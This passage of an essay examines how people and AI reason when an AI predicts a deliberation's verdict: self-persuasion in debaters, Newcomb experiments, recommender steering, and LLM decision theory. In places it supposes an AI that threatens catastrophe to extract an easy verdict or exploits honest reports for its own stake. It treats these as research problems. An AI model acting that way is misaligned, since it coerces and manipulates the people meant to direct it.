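The entry for judgement allows for a kind of overlap that Hieronymi describes. Suppose you are hiring someone to run a propaganda campaign, and a candidate has made you wish you believed she was the best person for the job. Her success in doing so is evidence that she is. Similarly, if the deliberators find that the AI would botch an ambitious plan, they have both a motive to conclude in favour of a modest one and good evidence that the AI should carry out the modest plan.

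Not everyone accepts that usefulness is the wrong kind of reason for belief. Gertken and Kiesewetter note in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons* that the distinction now figures in the dispute between evidentialists and pragmatists. A pragmatist could say that the mob gives you a genuine reason to believe the butler is guilty, but you could not acquire the belief just by noticing that reason. You would have to produce it indirectly, perhaps by rereading the evidence against the butler and avoiding the rest. Deliberators who wanted to believe a profitable verdict would have to do the same. Choosing what to read is an action, so the profit would be an ordinary reason for it.

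### A prize for intending

Actions are usually justified by their effects, so decisions about what to do might seem easier to influence than beliefs. The philosopher Gregory Kavka tested this in 1983 with a puzzle that grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will already be in your account by then. You may not use tricks such as a side bet or a machine that would force you to drink.

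Kavka concluded that you could not form the intention to drink. You know that by the afternoon you will have the money and no reason to drink, so you do not expect to. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, calls this the received view, although the philosopher David Gauthier has argued against it.

Hinchman complicates the puzzle with a case in which you have an important lecture to prepare, and reconsidering whether to drink the toxin would be worse for you than drinking it. You can then reasonably expect not to reconsider. But the benefit of not reconsidering gives you no reason to drink, because it would be the same whatever you had planned to do. Hinchman once thought that expecting not to reconsider made it possible to intend to drink.

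The demon's threat has no bearing on what is admirable, so a payoff alone cannot determine what is good. Kavka's toxin case shows that a payoff for making a decision is not enough to determine what to do, although the effects of the act could be.

How this applies to the deliberators depends on what the AI follows. If it follows the verdict they would output, they are like people whom the billionaire pays to drink, who can weigh the drawbacks and do it. If it follows what they really judge best, the reward depends on a state of mind that they can't produce just by wanting the reward. Designers could therefore block direct strategy by having the AI follow the judgement. But that would also give the deliberators a motive to manipulate themselves, and nobody could enforce a ban on self-manipulation in a deliberation that never takes place.

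The toxin puzzle also applies to strategies the deliberators might want to adopt. A policy of refusing to give in to threats helps because the AI foresees it, but carrying it out against an AI that persists anyway only does harm. Causal reasoners may see the value of intending to refuse and still be unable to form that intention. Updateless reasoners can form it because they would actually refuse, just as they would drink the toxin.

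### Saying one thing and judging another

Even if the payoff cannot change what the deliberators judge, they might find it hard to keep stating one thing while judging another. Hinchman describes, but rejects, an argument for this by the philosopher David Velleman. In a prisoner's dilemma whose players can talk, you might promise to cooperate while planning to betray the other player. You then consider how the other player would see your plan. If they see through it, it is pointless and you should drop it. But if they see that you have dropped it, they will trust you, and the plan would work after all. This reasoning keeps repeating, so you never reach a stable understanding of what you are doing.

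Velleman calls this way of treating what you say *instrumental*, and recommends an *expressive* approach, in which you present yourself as you are. He doesn't think people are always bound to be honest, but he thinks honesty makes more sense to the person who practises it.

Hinchman replies that it is enough if your plan would make sense to an accomplice, who can recognize the deception without spoiling it. The plan does not have to make sense to the person you are deceiving. Deliberators can be each other's accomplices. They can agree among themselves that they judge 60 to be right but will say 70, without confusing anyone in the group.

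The deliberators' audience is unusual, though, because an accurate AI detects every plan they make. Velleman's loop is then a real obstacle as well as an exercise in imagination, and a plan is worth making only if it still works when the AI knows about it. A refusal to give in to threats still works, and so does a stretch that leads to the right action even when the AI expects it. Neither deceives anyone, so the deliberators can record their reasons in the minutes.

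Keeping such minutes matters most in QACI, where a user's only collaborator is the same user in the next interval. If the user writes down "70 per cent" without the reason, the next user will take it for a sincere judgement and may add another ten points, so the verdict can drift even if no one deceives themselves.

### Debaters who come to believe their side

Decades of laboratory work support the claim that people come to believe what they defend, but most of it used novices and artificial tasks. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021), in *Self-Persuasion*, tested the claim on skilled debaters who badly wanted to win. They surveyed 473 people from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person in 2019 and two online in 2020 and 2021. The debates covered 19 motions, such as whether to regret the European Union's freedom of movement.

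At these events, the organisers announce a motion and assign debaters to a side at random. The debaters have 15 minutes to prepare and then argue for about an hour. Because the assignment is random, any average difference in belief between the two sides must come from debaters having to argue for their assigned side.

The researchers measured three things just before and just after each debate. Debaters estimated the probability that certain factual statements were true, such as one about British opinion of the Schengen Area. They also estimated the chance that teams arguing for the motion would win most of the parallel debates, excluding their own. Finally, they divided money between a neutral charity and one whose cause favoured one side of the motion. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning a cash prize, so they had a reason to report what they believed.

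| Gap between the two sides | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (percentage points) | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Confidence in the side's case (percentage points) | 5.9 | 7.9 (online events only) |
| Donations (steps on a nine-step scale) | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Before the debaters knew the motion, the two sides had the same factual beliefs. Fifteen minutes of preparation separated them by 7.2 points. Schwardmann and colleagues compared the debaters' beliefs with the judges' and conclude that both sides moved equally, which would mean about 3.6 points each.

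Skill and warnings offer only weak protection against this bias. Debaters with more than the median experience showed a gap in factual beliefs of about 4 points, compared with 10 for the others, but they were no less biased in their confidence. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. The judges at the online events expected the bias and overestimated it, so it evidently persists even though the debating community knows about it.

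Hearing the other side did not remove the gap either. During the online debates, the number of opposing arguments debaters could list rose from 2.8 to 3.5, but neither their factual beliefs nor their confidence clearly converged. Part of the bias arose because debaters had worked harder to find arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when they judged the case as a whole.

These results support the claim that defending a verdict can lead people to believe it, but the effect is modest, about a fifth of the average in comparable laboratory studies. The donation results bear most directly on what people value, and they are the least clear. Before the debate, the gap in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. It was larger at in-person events, at 0.28 of a step, and the researchers suspect that online debaters rushed the question. Political leanings made more difference,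 with a gap of 0.38 of a step between debaters who were politically aligned with the motion and those who were not. Fifteen minutes of advocacy seems to shift beliefs about facts more easily than what people care about.

The change could build up over centuries if the group repeatedly adds a strategic margin to a judgement that earlier margins have already moved. Suppose the group that thinks 60 per cent of the land should stay wild always asks for ten points more than it judges right, and each round of defending a figure moves its judgement a tenth of the way towards that figure. After one round it judges 61 per cent right and asks for 71. After thirty rounds it sincerely judges that 90 per cent should stay wild. If it had worked out its request once, from its first judgement, its judgement would have drifted towards 70 per cent and never passed it.

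The debating experiments cannot show whether people drift like this, because debaters were given a new motion and a randomly assigned side in each round, so nobody had to defend one position for long. The effect does outlast the debate, since about 80 per cent of the after-debate gap in factual beliefs at the online events remained the next day.

The random draw also helped by making many debaters argue against their own politics. The gap in factual beliefs between political camps shrank from 4.6 points before the debates to 1.4 after them. If the deliberators also drew sides by lot, and redrew them often, they might lose some of their existing prejudices without acquiring lasting new ones.

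The claim that the AI cannot tell a drifted verdict from a sincere one is doubtful. An AI that modelled the deliberation closely could detect that the group's judgement rose whenever the group defended a higher figure, even without a new argument. But an AI whose goal is defined by the final verdict has no reason to discount the verdict on those grounds unless its designers tell it to.

### Deliberators who learn that they are hypothetical

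Deliberators might also change their values because of what they learn about themselves, without any bargaining. Christiano says he would rethink how much hypothetical people matter if he turned out to be one. That change need not rest on the wrong kind of reason, even though it looks suspiciously convenient. Someone who learns that they are hypothetical, and that they think and feel, seems to have excellent evidence that hypothetical people think and feel.

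However, the evidence may not exist. If the AI predicts the deliberation by general inference and nobody runs it, nobody has had the experiences that would justify the conclusion. The AI would still have to work out what the person in the definition would conclude, and would act on a belief that is false in the case it is about. If the AI simulates the deliberators in detail and such simulations are conscious, the belief is true. The deliberators would reason the same way in both cases.

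In the 2012 discussion, one reader feared that an AI that counted simulated people equally would neglect everyone outside the simulation, because the simulated people would be far more numerous. But the reader was also unwilling to count people for less just because they were in a machine.

Selfish deliberators can direct the AI to serve them instead of the people outside without having changed psychologically. If a simulated copy says "I want a long and pleasant life" for the same reasons as the person whose brain the researchers scanned, each is wishing for their own life to go well.

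In Christiano's construction, the AI has little to offer a selfish copy, who already has an unlimited computer. The copy might want the AI to run the simulation in the physical world if it thought this would make its life more real. Otherwise it would have no selfish reason to command the AI, but also none to think carefully about the outside world. Updateless reasoning would help, because a selfish person choosing a policy before the scan would want any later copy to look after the biological original, and an updateless copy would keep to that policy.

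### Sincere answers to different questions

A defender of strategy can say that weighing effects is part of answering sincerely. A doctor who knows that a patient always takes half the prescribed dose may prescribe 20 milligrams so that the patient takes 10. If a colleague asks which dose is best, the doctor will say 10. Both answers are honest, because they answer different questions. If the designers ask "What should the AI do?", a conscientious person would consider the AI's abilities and likely mistakes, among other things. If they ask "What instruction should we give it?", that person would also consider how the AI would respond to the wording.

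This defence clears the deliberators of dishonesty, but the designers may still not learn what is good. If the AI will wreck the world unless the deliberators return an easy verdict, that verdict might be their sincere answer to "What instruction should we give it?" The designers would then learn only which instruction was the least bad under threat. They could ask for a ranking of outcomes instead, but if the AI acts on the ranking, the deliberators have a reason to slant that too.

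The deliberators could protect their judgement by recording it before they think about strategy. The group in the land example would write down 60 and its reasons, and only then consider what to output. If it favoured 90 some centuries later, it could look for the arguments that had changed its mind. It could keep 90 if it found good new arguments, but should go back to 60 if it found only a long history of asking for more than it wanted.

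The record works best as a check that the AI does not act on, because the deliberators would write it strategically if the AI followed it. An early record would also preserve the group's early ignorance, so the group should make a new one each time it finishes with a subject, before it considers how the AI will respond.

QACI users know the plan from the start, so they cannot have a period of complete innocence. They could still divide the work, using some intervals to ask only what is good and later ones to ask how to express it. Christiano's deliberators could go further and raise some members of their community without knowledge of the AI.

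### An AI that does the strategic work

It might be better to remove the reason for strategy. Economists who design auctions and voting rules use a result called the *revelation principle*. If people do best under some set of rules by misreporting what they want, another set leads to the same outcome and gives them no reason to misreport. The new rules take each person's honest report and apply the strategy that person would have used under the old rules.

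Let θ stand for what the deliberators judge best, g(v) for what the AI does if it expects the verdict v, and u(x, θ) for how good they think an action x is. Suppose that their strategy is to give the verdict σ(θ), and that no other verdict would serve them better:

u(g(σ(θ)), θ) ≥ u(g(v), θ) for every verdict v

Now replace the AI with one that asks what they judge best. Given a report r, it works out the verdict they would have given, σ(r), and does what the old AI would have done in response:

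f(r) = g(σ(r))

If the deliberators report honestly, then r = θ and the new AI does g(σ(θ)), as the old AI did. If they report something else, it does g(σ(r)). They could already have got the old AI to do that by giving the verdict σ(r), and by the inequality, g(σ(r)) is no better for them than g(σ(θ)). So they gain nothing by misreporting.

In the doctor's case, a pharmacist who knew that the patient halved every dose could double whatever the doctor recommended. The doctor would write 10, the pharmacist would put 20 on the label, and the patient would take 10.

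The doctor and the pharmacist each have to know how the other handles the dose. If both doubled it, the patient would take 20. An AI that corrected for strategy would likewise need an accurate idea of which strategy it was replacing, and the deliberators would need to trust it to make the correction.

The AI must also keep to the rule f after it receives an honest report. The proof requires a neutral mediator, but an AI built to Christiano's 2012 design would have a stake in the outcome. Unless the designers could bind it to f, it would use the deliberators' honesty to get a higher number.

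The proof also assumes that the deliberators care about their report only for its effect on the AI. If honest reporting took more effort than misreporting, they might misreport to save effort. The principle doesn't give anyone a reason to form a careful judgement, because it concerns only whether people will report the judgement they have. Causal reasoners who think the AI has already acted are still indifferent between all reports.

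If several deliberators report separately, each does best by reporting honestly if the others do too. Patterns in which everyone misreports may also be stable, and the principle cannot be used to predict which pattern will occur.

Even when all these conditions hold, the new AI only reproduces the old outcome. If the deliberators' best strategy was to give in to a threat, the new AI will give in on their behalf. The deliberators never have to state or defend anything they do not believe, so their judgement is not corrupted, but they get no more of what they want than before.

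### Whether there is an uncorrupted verdict to protect

The revelation principle assumes that the deliberators already have a judgement, θ, but they are deliberating because they have not yet formed one. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that reflection has a single correct end point even when nobody is being strategic.

Carlsmith examines the view that something is valuable for you if, and because, an idealised version of you would value it. If a robot had the goal "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its code, we could easily check whether making it wiser had changed that goal. People instead have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, which idealisation is supposed to turn into coherent values. On this view, we can't use people's true values to test whether the idealisation went wrong, because the idealisation determines what those values are.

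Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Suppose you consider yourself an altruist and learn that it would convert you too. You might call its effect brainwashing before reading it, but you would call it insight afterwards. An idealised version of you that had read everything would have read this novel, and so might be an egoist.

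Carlsmith considers several ways to pick out the right process of reflection and finds problems with all of them. Giving people full information does not tell them how to resolve conflicts among their values, and they might reach different conclusions if they learned the same facts in a different order. Relying on their present views about how to reflect does not help if those views conflict or are mistaken. Relying on the views of their idealised selves is circular, since someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips could sincerely endorse the brainwashing. One can also always add more copies of the person, more years of thought and more checks on the checks, with no obvious place to stop.

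If Carlsmith is right, there may be many verdicts that the deliberators could have reached without strategy, so corruption cannot simply mean departing from a single one. These verdicts could still agree about a great deal. Carlsmith doubts, for example, that many of his possible idealised selves would want to maximise helium. If nearly every deliberation without strategy would reject torture and a strategic one endorsed it, we would have good reason to blame the strategy. But if deliberations without strategy would recommend leaving anywhere from 55 to 65 per cent of land wild, a strategic push from 60 to 62 per cent might matter no more than the order in which the deliberators read their books.

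Carlsmith also discusses testing for suspicious influences by asking whether the same process would have persuaded someone of anything at all. The debaters' drift fails this test badly, because they would have drifted the other way if they had drawn the opposite side. A belief that deliberators acquire by defending whatever verdict suits the AI also fails. But the test is not decisive, because people's love for their home towns fails it too. They would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few of them see this as a defect.

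On Hinchman's account of commitment, you can form an intention only if you expect that, after acting on it, you will not have good reason to regret having trusted the self that formed it. In the toxin case, you would have such a reason, because you would have made yourself ill for nothing. Deliberators could use this as a further test by asking whether their later selves would regret having relied on their earlier ones.

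A lack of regret proves little by itself, since the egoist novel's converts have no regrets. The deliberators could also ask their earlier selves whether they would accept a given way of changing their minds, before telling them where it leads. People who have not yet heard an argument against slavery can agree in advance to follow good arguments, even if the conclusion would shock them, but few would agree in advance to adopt whatever values they held after a century of defending them to an AI.

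## What people and language models do when they know they are predicted

Experiments can test how people reason when something is predicting them, but not how the deliberators should reason, which has to be argued. No experiment can give people centuries to think or make the fate of the world depend on a forecast of their conclusion. The existing ones use a few dollars, some minutes of music or a question typed to a language model.

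### Giving up a sure dollar

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,305 participants in total, based on Newcomb's problem. In the basic version, Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but the researchers told them nothing about the AI's accuracy. No AI actually made predictions, and in the first study the supposed prediction was "one box" for everyone.

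For comparison, other participants heard that a random device had filled Box B. In the second study, some participants first had a short chat with GPT-4.1 about how they make decisions or watched practice draws from the random generator. The third study used stories instead of money. In one, a firm has already decided whether to offer you a job, and will do so only if it predicted that you would not interview elsewhere. Another firm then invites you to an interview. Each participant read one story with no prediction, one with an AI predictor and one with a human expert as the predictor.

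| Study | What decided the outcome | Share who gave up the sure gain |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | Random wheel | 26.0% |
| | AI | 41.0% |
| Second (601 people) | Random generator, with or without practice draws | 15.3% |
| | AI, no chat | 45.0% |
| | AI, after a chat | 42.0% |
| Third (303 people) | No prediction | 10.6% |
| | AI | 26.7% |
| | Human expert | 36.6% |

Across the first two studies, the AI label multiplied the odds that people gave up the dollar by 3.39. Chatting with the AI, beliefs about free will and feelings about AI made no clear difference. People who knew more about AI or liked taking risks gave up the dollar more often.

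The design rules out several explanations. The payoffs alone cannot explain the difference, because they were the same with the random device. The AI did not persuade anyone, since it gave no advice and people saw its supposed prediction only after they had chosen. Generosity and reputation had no part in the money studies, because no other player stood to gain. Ignorance about AI is an unlikely cause, because the people who gave up the dollar most often were not those who knew least about AI. The stories are weaker evidence, because people had other reasons for their answers. For example, some did not want to work for a company that let an AI guess their plans.

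Naito and Shirado calculate that one-boxing reduced participants' earnings by between 10.7 and 42.9 per cent, compared with what they would have earned if everyone had taken both boxes. They lost money because the prediction was fake. If the AI had predicted both one-boxers and two-boxers correctly more than two-thirds of the time, one-boxers would have earned more on average.

### Predictive binding

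In Naito and Shirado's explanation, which they call *predictive binding*, people believe that the system can foresee what they expect to do and that they will do it. If both beliefs are strong, the only outcomes that seem possible are taking one box and finding $3, or taking both and getting $1.

This is close to evidential reasoning, but the participants' own estimates do not quite support that interpretation. After choosing, people in the second study's AI conditions guessed that the AI would be right about 62 per cent of the time. At that accuracy, the expected payoff is 0.62 × $3 = $1.86 for taking one box and $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14 for taking both, so the average participant should have taken both even on evidential grounds. People who took one box also did not rate the AI as significantly more accurate than those who took both did.

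Naito and Shirado attribute the remaining difference to the second belief, which they call internal coherence. Each participant chose only once, so they could not measure it for individuals and instead estimated it for each condition with a statistical model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.68 with the AI and 0.44 with the random generator, but the probability that the AI raised it was only 82.6 per cent. A model mixing causal and evidential reasoning fitted the choices slightly better than a purely evidential one, and both fitted clearly better than a purely causal one. The experiments therefore give stronger evidence that the label "AI" changes what people do than they give for any explanation of why.

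Some of the one-boxing was probably due to confusion. One participant stated the evidential argument well, explaining that with an accurate AI, the only way to earn more was to commit to Box B. But others expected the AI to predict that they would play safe, and took only Box B to defy it. If they had been right, Box B would have been empty and they would have left with nothing. The fact that 15.3 per cent gave up a dollar when playing against a random generator also suggests that some people misunderstood the game or enjoyed the gamble.

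In the fourth study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the result after each. When the AI always predicted one box, the share who took one box stayed about the same. When it always predicted two boxes, that share fell from about 51 to 31 per cent. The AI's apparent accuracy therefore rose from 48.5 to 69.3 per cent, although it never changed its prediction. Similarly, deliberators who can see that the AI has acted on a prediction of haste might become hasty.

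The deliberators have a much stronger case for care than the participants had for taking one box, because the payoffs differ. In the experiment, the sure gain was a third of the uncertain one, so evidential reasoning favored one box only if the predictor's accuracy was above two-thirds. In the care-or-haste example, the local stake is a hundredth of what the world could gain, so an accuracy above 0.505 is enough. People who trusted an AI as much as these participants did would have good evidential reason to be careful. But more than half of the participants in the AI conditions took both boxes, and higher stakes might not change the mind of someone who reasons causally.

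It is also unclear how long reflection would affect people's choices. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing*, a blog post from 2025, collects survey results from groups that have thought about the problem more than most. Among decision theorists, 73 per cent favoured two boxes and 20 per cent one. Among philosophers in general, 39 per cent favoured two boxes and 31 per cent one. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong readers, 7 per cent favoured two boxes and 63 per cent one. People chose to join these communities, so the surveys cannot show that either community changed anyone's mind. Still, years of thought have not produced agreement, which gives designers a reason to care about whom they choose as deliberators.

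### Listeners who train their music player

Users of a recommender system, unlike participants in Newcomb's problem, can affect the system's predictions, because it keeps learning from what they do. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people use this ability. They recruited 750 people and analysed data from 657. Each person listened to songs the player picked at random in two five-minute sessions.

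The researchers told half the participants that the music player would recommend music to them at the end, and the other half that it was learning what people in general like. Before the second session, they told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. They told the rest nothing new.

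Participants who believed that likes and dislikes counted most gave 11.7 of them on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time counted most. The promise of recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds. They spent less time on each song, as though they were trying to register as many reactions as possible.

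Cen and colleagues think that hints in the instructions cannot fully explain how participants behaved. Promising recommendations also raised the number of clicks on controls such as pause and rewind by 6.9, although nobody had told participants that those clicks mattered. Participants who were told about listening time gave fewer likes and dislikes than those who were told nothing, although their instructions did not mention likes.

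The researchers found no clear sign that information about the algorithm mattered most to participants who expected recommendations. This fits the strategic explanation less well, because it should have mattered most to them if people were trying to improve their own recommendations. Habit may be part of the reason, since nearly half of the participants said they steer the algorithms they use in daily life. Some ignore things they like to avoid seeing too many of them, and others keep separate accounts for different moods.

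### What steering does to inferred preferences

A platform usually assumes that what people do with a song shows how much they like it. In Cen and colleagues' model, this holds for a *naive* user, who responds to each song z with whatever behaviour b gives the most enjoyment at the time:

choose b to maximise U(z, b)

A *strategic* user looks ahead over T songs and chooses a way of behaving, π, that takes into account how today's behaviour affects tomorrow's songs:

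choose π to maximise E[U(z₁, b₁) + U(z₂, b₂) + … + U(z_T, b_T)]

A user's choices can depend on what they believe about the algorithm, so the same tastes can produce different data. Suppose you would get 1 unit of pleasure from a sentimental song, but you think playing it to the end will bring ten similar songs, each 0.2 units worse than what you would otherwise hear. Playing it gains 1 unit and loses 2, so you skip it. The platform records that you dislike the song, although you would have played it on a device that didn't learn from what you played.

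More data of the same kind does not help a platform tell whether users skip something out of boredom or to steer the algorithm, because the skip looks the same either way. The platform may also change its algorithm in response to what it learns. Users then have a different algorithm to steer, and the old data no longer show how they will behave.

An AI that predicts deliberators has the same problem if it learns from records of their behaviour, because many of those records come from people who knew an algorithm was tracking them. People who expected such an AI to study them would have even more reason to exaggerate what they care about. Causal reasoners lose this reason once the AI has its data, so the music experiment is more relevant to the people who supply the data than to the deliberators.

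It also doesn't establish whether steering changes what people value. The model assumes that listeners' tastes stay fixed while their behaviour changes, and ten minutes with a music player is too short to test that assumption well. The debating experiments are better evidence about the risk of changing people's values.

### What language models say they would choose

Language models may predict the verdict, and designers might also use them to stand in for deliberators, as researchers do with digital twins. How the models reason about being predicted matters in either role.

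In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions on Newcomb-like problems, now called DTBench. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the current version has 407 questions with right answers and 130 about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Random guessing gets 40 per cent of the first kind right. In the early results, models with better scores were also more likely to take one box, and later models show the same pattern.

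The questions with right answers are now too easy for the best models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98 per cent of them correctly. A model like this can work out what each decision theory recommends, but it won't necessarily act on any of those theories. The index, which measures reasoning ability, leaves out the attitude questions.

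When asked directly, models have favoured one box for some time. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* put the problem once to each of nine models in mid-2025, and all nine chose one box, although one did so only after the questioner insisted on an answer. The post calls this surprising because philosophers tend to favour two boxes. It suggests several possible causes, including forum posts in the training data, companies copying one another's models, and one-boxing being the better choice for something that others can simulate.

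Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the large prize is $1,001 instead of $1 million. Taking one box is then worth about $991 and taking both is worth about $1,010, so evidential reasoning favours taking both. When a questioner made this change in early 2026, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to two boxes, but other leading models stayed with one. Grok 4 chose one box even after working out roughly these sums. Some models may therefore have learned "take one box" as the answer to a famous puzzle. Deliberators facing an unfamiliar problem about values could not rely on a learned answer.

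### What they choose when something depends on it

A model gives up nothing by stating a choice. *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* points out that an agent facing an imperfect predictor has a reason to praise one-boxing and then take both boxes. It also raises the question of how saying differs from doing for a language model, which acts only by producing text. One practical answer is to look at cases where the model's choice leads to a reward.

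Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each copy got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, it got 2 points and the other lost 1. The training compared 16 answers at a time, scored each by how it would do against the others, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

If ten of the 16 cooperate and six betray, each cooperator meets nine cooperators and six betrayers, and averages (9 − 6)/15 = 0.2 points. Each betrayer meets ten cooperators and five betrayers, and averages 20/15, or about 1.33. The training therefore rewards betrayal, although the group would do best if everyone cooperated. Kimi learned to betray. It also became 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory, and 24 of its answers to DTBench's attitude questions moved from the evidential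 to the causal side, while two moved the other way.

The set-up was deliberately simple, and ordinary training may have a much weaker effect. But it shows that a model's decision theory can be a by-product of how its training assigned rewards. Designers who used such a model as a deliberator could get a hasty verdict for reasons unrelated to anyone's values.

### An agent told how accurate the predictor is

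In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built an agent that chooses whole policies. The agent uses infra-Bayesianism, a theory of decision-making for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. When it has no good basis for assigning probabilities, it chooses the policy with the best worst-case result.

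In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque one $10 or nothing. The agent takes one box with probability p, and a predictor of accuracy α reads p directly. The agent's average reward is

10 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

When the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, the agent's expected reward rises with its probability of taking one box. At an accuracy of 0.9, always taking one box earns 9 on average, and always taking both earns 2. The agent took one box when accuracy was above 0.55 and both when it was below, and earned the best available average reward over 1,000 rounds.

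Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and only had to find the best p. They did not run causal or evidential agents. They argue that a causal agent would take both boxes, and they accept that an evidential agent would take one box, as theirs does. The test confirms only that the program calculates correctly, so it gives the deliberators no new reason to prefer one theory. Unlike the agent, the deliberators would not know the AI's accuracy or have a table of payoffs for their values.

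The agent did learn in another test, which had no predictor. It repeatedly chose between two arms of a gambling machine, and in "risky" worlds the higher-reward arm occasionally deducted 1,000 points. The score was regret, the number of points an agent lost compared with the best policy for that world.

| Agent | Share of worlds that are risky | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
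| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| Ordinary Bayesian, correct expectations | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| Ordinary Bayesian, expects 1% | 99% | 609.6 | 65% |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | 39.6 | 0% |
| Ordinary Bayesian, correct expectations | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

These results are more relevant to hedging than to Newcomb's problem. Assuming the worst protected the agent when it would otherwise have acted on a badly mistaken belief, but the agent lost nearly 40 points by doing so in mostly safe worlds. An AI unsure of the deliberators' verdict would face a similar trade-off.

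### A closer experiment

An experiment closer to the deliberators' case would need a question about values, a real prediction and an incentive to rush. Suppose groups of five spend up to a month deciding how to divide $10,000 between a charity that restores wetlands and one that builds homes. Before they start, an AI studies what the members have written and predicts their answer. The researchers then pay the charities according to the prediction, and the group's own answer doesn't affect the payments. Members can stop early without losing pay, so they gain free time by rushing.

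Other groups would get the same task, but each group's actual answer would decide the payment. A third set would know that a random draw had decided it. Comparing how long the groups worked and how well they dealt with objections would show whether people take care over a verdict they believe an AI has predicted. The researchers would first need to test the AI on earlier groups, including some that hurried, to make sure it did not predict that every group would be careful.

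To test whether the prediction makes members less sincere, the researchers could ask for their private judgements before explaining the prediction, at the end, and some months later. They could also tell some groups that the AI tends to guess too close to an even split. If those groups asked for more extreme divisions but their private judgements stayed the same, they would be acting strategically without having corrupted their values. If their private judgements shifted along with their requests, there would be much better support for the worry that members talk themselves into the positions they request.

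Language models would allow longer deliberations and many more of them. A researcher could run a model once, act on its verdict, and then run it again, telling it that the earlier run had settled the outcome. This would help separate evidential from updateless reasoning. Suppose a model knows that it is careful in 90 per cent of such runs. The earlier run was careful with probability 0.9 whatever this one does, so evidential reasoning gives this run no reason for care. Updateless reasoning still favours a policy of care in every run. The researcher could vary the stories and payoffs by program to reduce the chance of memorised answers. *Lielo valodas modeļu lēmumu teorētiskā uzvedība Ņūkomba tipa problēmās*, a University of Latvia thesis on language models and Newcomb-like problems, did this with 64 problems and 15 models.

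A month is much shorter than the deliberations that Christiano and Leake have in mind, and $10,000 is a far smaller stake than the fate of the world. Researchers could give some groups a day and others a week or a month, and also vary the sum. They would at least learn whether people become more or less careful when they have longer to think about the prediction, and whether larger stakes change this.
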